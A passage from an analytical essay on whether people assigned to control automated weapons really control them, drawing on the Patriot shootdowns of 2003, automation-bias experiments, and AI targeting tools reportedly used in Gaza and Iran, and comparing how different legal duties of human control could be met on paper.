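Sceptics had predicted that each government would interpret "control" to suit its own weapons, and much of this record fits that prediction. Before the group had adopted anything, Canada was treating the measures as options to choose from, the ICRC was treating them as a minimum, and Türkiye denied that the references to control added to existing law. Even Crootof's State Z, which considers the original programming sufficient control, could probably have joined the consensus by saying that its programmers exercised control indirectly. Nearly every change after March also loosened the text, apart from the brief return of the four technical terms.

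But the United States and Russia, which cut the most on the last day, kept the general word "control" and removed words that a tester could have turned into requirements, such as "reliable". The sceptics had not quite predicted this. A government has no need to delete a word that it can always stretch to fit its weapons. The effort that American and Russian lawyers put into these deletions suggests that they expected the specific terms to restrict them in a way that "control" alone would not.

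Some of the deletions have an innocent explanation, since "reliable" means little until somebody states an acceptable failure rate and the test conditions. According to the United Nations transcript, one delegation acknowledged on 2 September that these terms have separate technical meanings, and suggested requiring a system to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That seems a sensible compromise, and it would have left each state plenty of discretion. Russia offered to define the terms, but this was of little use with three days left because Russia would not accept them in the meantime. The result was much like the old deadlock over defining the weapons.

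One could call this an ordinary compromise because the reluctant states made concessions. In March the United States would not accept "human control", but six months later it joined a consensus on a text that requires control as well as human judgement. The control paragraphs apply to any weapon that meets the characterisation, whereas the old British definition exempted every weapon that existed at the time. The owner of a Harpy would have to be able to say who judged the attack and how anyone controlled the munition, even if the answer were imprecise.

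Some who had wanted more still supported the result. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but it called the agreement on core elements "no minor feat" and a solid basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch, which had published the list of losses, considered the text sufficient to begin negotiations. Their praise carries more weight than that of Switzerland and Brazil on 3 September, because those two states were describing a draft that still contained the four technical terms. Peru called the accountability provisions "major achievements" in another United Nations transcript, which also seems to date from that afternoon.

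On balance, the bargaining looks ordinary, but it removed some of the wording that would have made a loose reading of "control" hardest to defend. The reluctant governments also gave up little by agreeing, because the text binds nobody. The November conference was the first real test of whether they would begin turning the duty into law, and Russia would not agree even to the word "negotiate". Russia had said all along that it wanted no new restrictions, so its refusal does not show that it had joined the September consensus in bad faith. But Russia and Türkiye accepted the control paragraphs as a description of what the law already requires, while Austria accepted them as the first draft of a treaty.

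## Whether a person assigned to control a weapon really controls it

If states turn the 2026 elements into law, an army could comply with every paragraph on control and still give authority over a weapon to someone who lacks the time, information or ability to change what it does. Air defence crews are a good place to look for evidence of this problem, because they have worked with highly automated weapons for decades and official inquiries have examined some of their worst mistakes.

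### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is much more air traffic. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, and by 1992 he was urging the Army to be cautious with the automatic mode.

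Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew near the Iraqi border saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The object seemed to be flying straight at them. The system sent it a request for a friendly identification signal and got no reply. The crew fired and destroyed a British Tornado on its way back to base in Kuwait, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of air traffic. They had followed their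 rules of engagement. By this account a person decided to fire, which would have satisfied a treaty requiring human approval for every shot.

The inquiry also found that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault and that the Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. US Central Command put more weight on the equipment fault. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command concluded that the fault had led the Patriot to misidentify the aircraft.

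Commanders then kept the launchers on standby to take a second look before firing. On 2 April a Patriot falsely detected a ballistic missile, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused them to fire. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot died.

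In Central Command's somewhat different version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. In either version, people at several posts failed to provide the second look that commanders wanted. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for not aborting the shot after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

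The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, and the board thought the system's "largely automatic" operation was poorly suited to those conditions. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

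American air defence units already had to maintain "positive human control". Hawley says that nobody ever clearly defined this requirement, and that decision-makers thought little more than "a warm body" at the control station was enough to meet it. He concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. This is the personal account of a man whose warnings the Army had ignored, but both official reports support him on the main point, that crews learned to trust the system.

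### How the accepted standard fell

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators changed from controllers into supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator has to notice the rare moment when the system is wrong, although automation has removed most of the work that would have taught them how it behaves. Bode and Watts therefore disagree with supporters of a control duty, such as Docherty, who often treat air defence as the acceptable case.

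Bode and Watts think armed forces have come to regard this reduced role as normal without openly deciding to. If diplomats then write a rule requiring "meaningful" control, governments may assume that existing practice meets it.

People can lack real control over a weapon even when its software does not make the decision for them. Bode and Watts describe an Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020. The crew had been told to expect cruise missiles, had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and could not reach their superiors. Bode and Watts infer that the system was probably in manual mode, because its software would not have classified an airliner as a cruise missile. If so, the crew made the decision themselves, but with too little time and information to have much control. In another of their cases, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*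 shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct data from their own system.

The study chose its four systems because they had failed, so it cannot show how often crews control such weapons properly. When an operator correctly cancels an engagement, there is no wreckage for an inquiry to examine. The study is better evidence of what operators lacked in these cases than of a standard that has spread among the 89 or more armed forces that own air defence systems. The problem also seems to have outlasted the Patriot's early software. In December 2024, an American warship shot down a friendly Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine.

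### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

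When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background seemed to make people easier to sway than a minimal one. But these figures count all changed answers, and changing was sometimes the right thing to do.

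For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

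The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, practice scores and other differences, they estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. So even the cadets followed about one in twelve wrong recommendations, although they could have checked them.

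The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the adviser had supposedly undergone "extensive testing and training". That would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, since the researchers randomised the two separately. The cadets had no way to know this. A Patriot crew in 2003 was in a similar position, because its superiors had overrated the system.

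Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, they were already better at the task in practice rounds, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. The survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, was also very unlike an air defence shift. The general who commanded the Army's air defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The experiment also could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning.

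Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for weapons, improving the software could make the person checking it less useful, although there would be fewer mistakes to catch.

### Human approval in Gaza and Iran

A Patriot in automatic mode can attack by itself. The best-known reports from Gaza instead concern software that recommends targets to people. The text that states adopted in 2026 probably does not cover such software, and +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. But the software raises the same question of whether the person who approves its output is really in control.

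In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source says that officers often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people at one point, and officers reportedly knew that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. These press accounts rely on unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify them. According to The Conversation, the Israeli military replied that analysts must examine each target independently.

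Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, how officers used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. That would mean people controlled the policy, which matters for assigning responsibility, but it does not show that the officer reviewing a particular name had much control.

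The reported check also had a flaw that more time alone would not fix. Confirming that a target is a man does not show whether he was wrongly marked as a militant. If the 90 per cent figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been listed by mistake, and the check would have removed only the women among them. To catch the other mistakes, the officer would have had to look at evidence that could contradict the machine's classification.

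More of the information about the American strikes on Iran in 2026 comes from named officials. American forces struck more than 2,000 targets in roughly the first week, half of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The Maven Smart System combines intelligence data and helps staff identify targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said it had supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, Breaking Defense reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said humans always made the final decision to engage (Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*).

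None of these statements includes how long anyone spent on a target. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. With a hundred desks staffed around the clock, each target could get nearly two and a half hours, and planners may have approved many of the targets before the war. The pace alone therefore does not prove rubber-stamping, but it makes staffing important, and armies want this software partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps had earlier used Maven and 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000.

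The most serious known mistake of the campaign was a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites reports that officials blamed "human error in wartime", most likely a failure to update intelligence maps, and thought new technology was probably not the cause. Officials' statements to reporters are weaker evidence than a published inquiry. Even if the officials are right, the people who approved the strike may not have had the time or the means to discover that the maps were out of date. One expert quoted in the article feared that approval could become "a mere formality".

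### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine the concern is again about weapons that act by themselves, at least for the last part of the flight. Operators of the drones described earlier really do control the choice of target, but if jamming cuts the link, the drone steers itself to the chosen vehicle and the operator cannot act on anything new.

How much this matters depends on how long the drone flies on its own. There seems to be little public evidence on how long these final flights usually last or how often the drones hit something their operators did not choose.

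Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armies are deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine, and distinguishes these from the military AI used in Iran and Gaza. The ten drones in the attack near Bakhmut described earlier, which hunted within a chosen area, fit the description of autonomous weapons better than a drone that only finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator has picked.

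### Schwarz's argument about moral judgement

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, thinks the problem is more fundamental than badly run command posts. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, she argues that such technology shapes how its users think, so people are wrong to see it as a neutral tool. She describes three ways it reduces users' room for moral judgement.

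One limit on human control is cognitive. People can reason slowly and deliberately or quickly and automatically, and they tend to reason quickly when using computers. They then fill gaps with a familiar story and fail to notice what evidence is missing. Another limit is knowledge. An AI system can use only what somebody has turned into data, and it handles fixed categories such as chairs or cats better than shifting ones such as enmity. If even its engineers cannot follow its calculations, a commander can hardly challenge them. The last limit is time. These weapons are attractive mainly for their speed, which leaves people less time to intervene, and a system's recommendation also makes people feel that somebody must act on it.

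Schwarz accepts that meaningful human control could be useful in legislation, but doubts that it can preserve moral agency in decisions to kill. If she is right, a weapon could pass a legal test of control even though its operator was no longer making a moral decision.

The Tornado crew fits her account of time pressure well. The experiments partly support her account of automatic reasoning, since the cadets did not follow most of the wrong advice. She concedes that training and experience might overcome the cognitive limit, though she thinks opaque AI would make it harder for people to understand accurately how the system works.

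Her argument about time is also stronger against approving individual shots than against setting limits in advance. A commander can spend an afternoon deciding where a radar-hunting munition may fly, and for how long, without being rushed by the munition's speed, although the decision is about a kind of target instead of a particular one.

### Which duties are easiest to satisfy on paper

This difference suggests a way to compare the duties states might adopt. A duty is weak if an army can comply with it without changing the outcome of any attack.

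| Duty | How an army could comply without real control | What could reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| A person is at the console | Seat a poorly trained operator there | A test of whether the operator can intervene in time |
| A person approves each strike | Approve every recommendation within seconds | Records of what the person checked and how often they refused |
| Limits on area and time | Make the limits so wide that they rarely stop anything | A comparison with how quickly the situation on the ground changes |
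| Limits on target type | Use a very broad target profile | A test of the profile on civilian and friendly objects |

A requirement that a person be present is the easiest to satisfy, and one that they give approval is only a little harder. Limits on area, time and target type protect better against inattention because they still work when the operator is tired or too trusting. For example, a munition that runs out of fuel after twenty minutes stops searching even if no one is watching.

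The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado thought the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered models from all over the world, should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria might have saved the aircraft without asking anything more of the Patriot's crew. But Bode and Watts point out that if the criteria are too precise, the system may fail to recognise a real missile, so an army that tightens them has to accept some extra danger to its own troops.

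In the F-18 case, a narrower profile might not have excluded the false track, because the track looked like a ballistic missile. Keeping the launchers on standby also limited when the system could fire, but a single misunderstood order removed that limit.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) would not rely on limits alone, and criticise a Dutch approach that leaves a weapon unrestrained after deployment, especially where civilians are present. But they would make exceptions for systems such as Iron Dome. A writer in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that in some cases, such as ship defences facing very fast threats, having a human in the loop is worse than having none. Requiring the crew to approve every shot in such cases would almost guarantee that their control was only nominal, so regulating when they may switch the system on would be more honest.

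Limits on a weapon do much less when software recommends the targets. If an officer approves the wrong house, a guided bomb will hit that house precisely, and the bomb has no search area to reduce. Human review may be the last safeguard between a wrong entry on the target list and a strike, so states cannot simply replace the duty to approve targets with limits on the weapon. They would have to specify what the reviewer must check.

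### Whether training, design and slower procedures help

Defenders of human control can reply that all these failures have remedies. The Patriot crews were badly prepared, and Hawley says that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army had reduced their training and the experience required of them. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, according to an account that Bode and Watts cite. Better-prepared people might have done better, and the West Point results are at least consistent with this.

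After 2003, the Army added oversight to the chain of command, included similar incidents in training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, that routine personnel policy moved people on before they became proficient, and that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had also found in 2013 that training did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements. These findings are evidence against modest reforms, but the Army never tried the much longer training that Hawley recommended, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

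He does think some organisations manage complex and dangerous systems reliably, such as those that run air traffic control and nuclear submarines. Their staff stay wary of what could go wrong and practise on difficult cases. Bode and Watts also consider rigorous training necessary, but "not a panacea". They think an operator needs to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decision and abort the attack. Training helps mostly with understanding the system, and could not have given the Tornado crew the radio equipment that was still in transit.

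Better interfaces might help people scrutinise decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that the most effective designs encourage users to verify the machine's output independently. Explanations do not always have this effect, and ones that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. When an officer reviews a target, showing recent images before the software's recommendation might therefore work better than adding a paragraph defending that recommendation.

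Armies may buy software without checking for such features. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows an imagined AI targeting program through one of the Pentagon's purchasing procedures. The program manager must follow the department's policies on responsible AI, but the procedure has no fixed step for verifying, before development goes ahead, that human oversight is technically possible.

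Slowing the process down is probably the most direct way to restore control. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more during the campaign, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain permission, and Hawley says it was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them.

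That drawback applies only to weapons that defend against something already in the air. A suspected militant's house is not an incoming threat, and although the suspect may leave, commanders usually have some choice about how long a review takes. Much of the time pressure on people who approve such targets comes from how many strikes their superiors want. Requiring a second source, or capping how many targets one officer may approve in a shift, would be practical for these strikes but not for a Patriot crew.

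An army could also test whether its reviewers have any effect by putting wrong recommendations into exercises, much as Kahn and colleagues did with the cadets, and counting how many the reviewers reject. The cadets' results came from easy pictures in a short survey. It would be more useful to test experienced officers at the end of a twelve-hour shift, with the software and workload they would have in a war.
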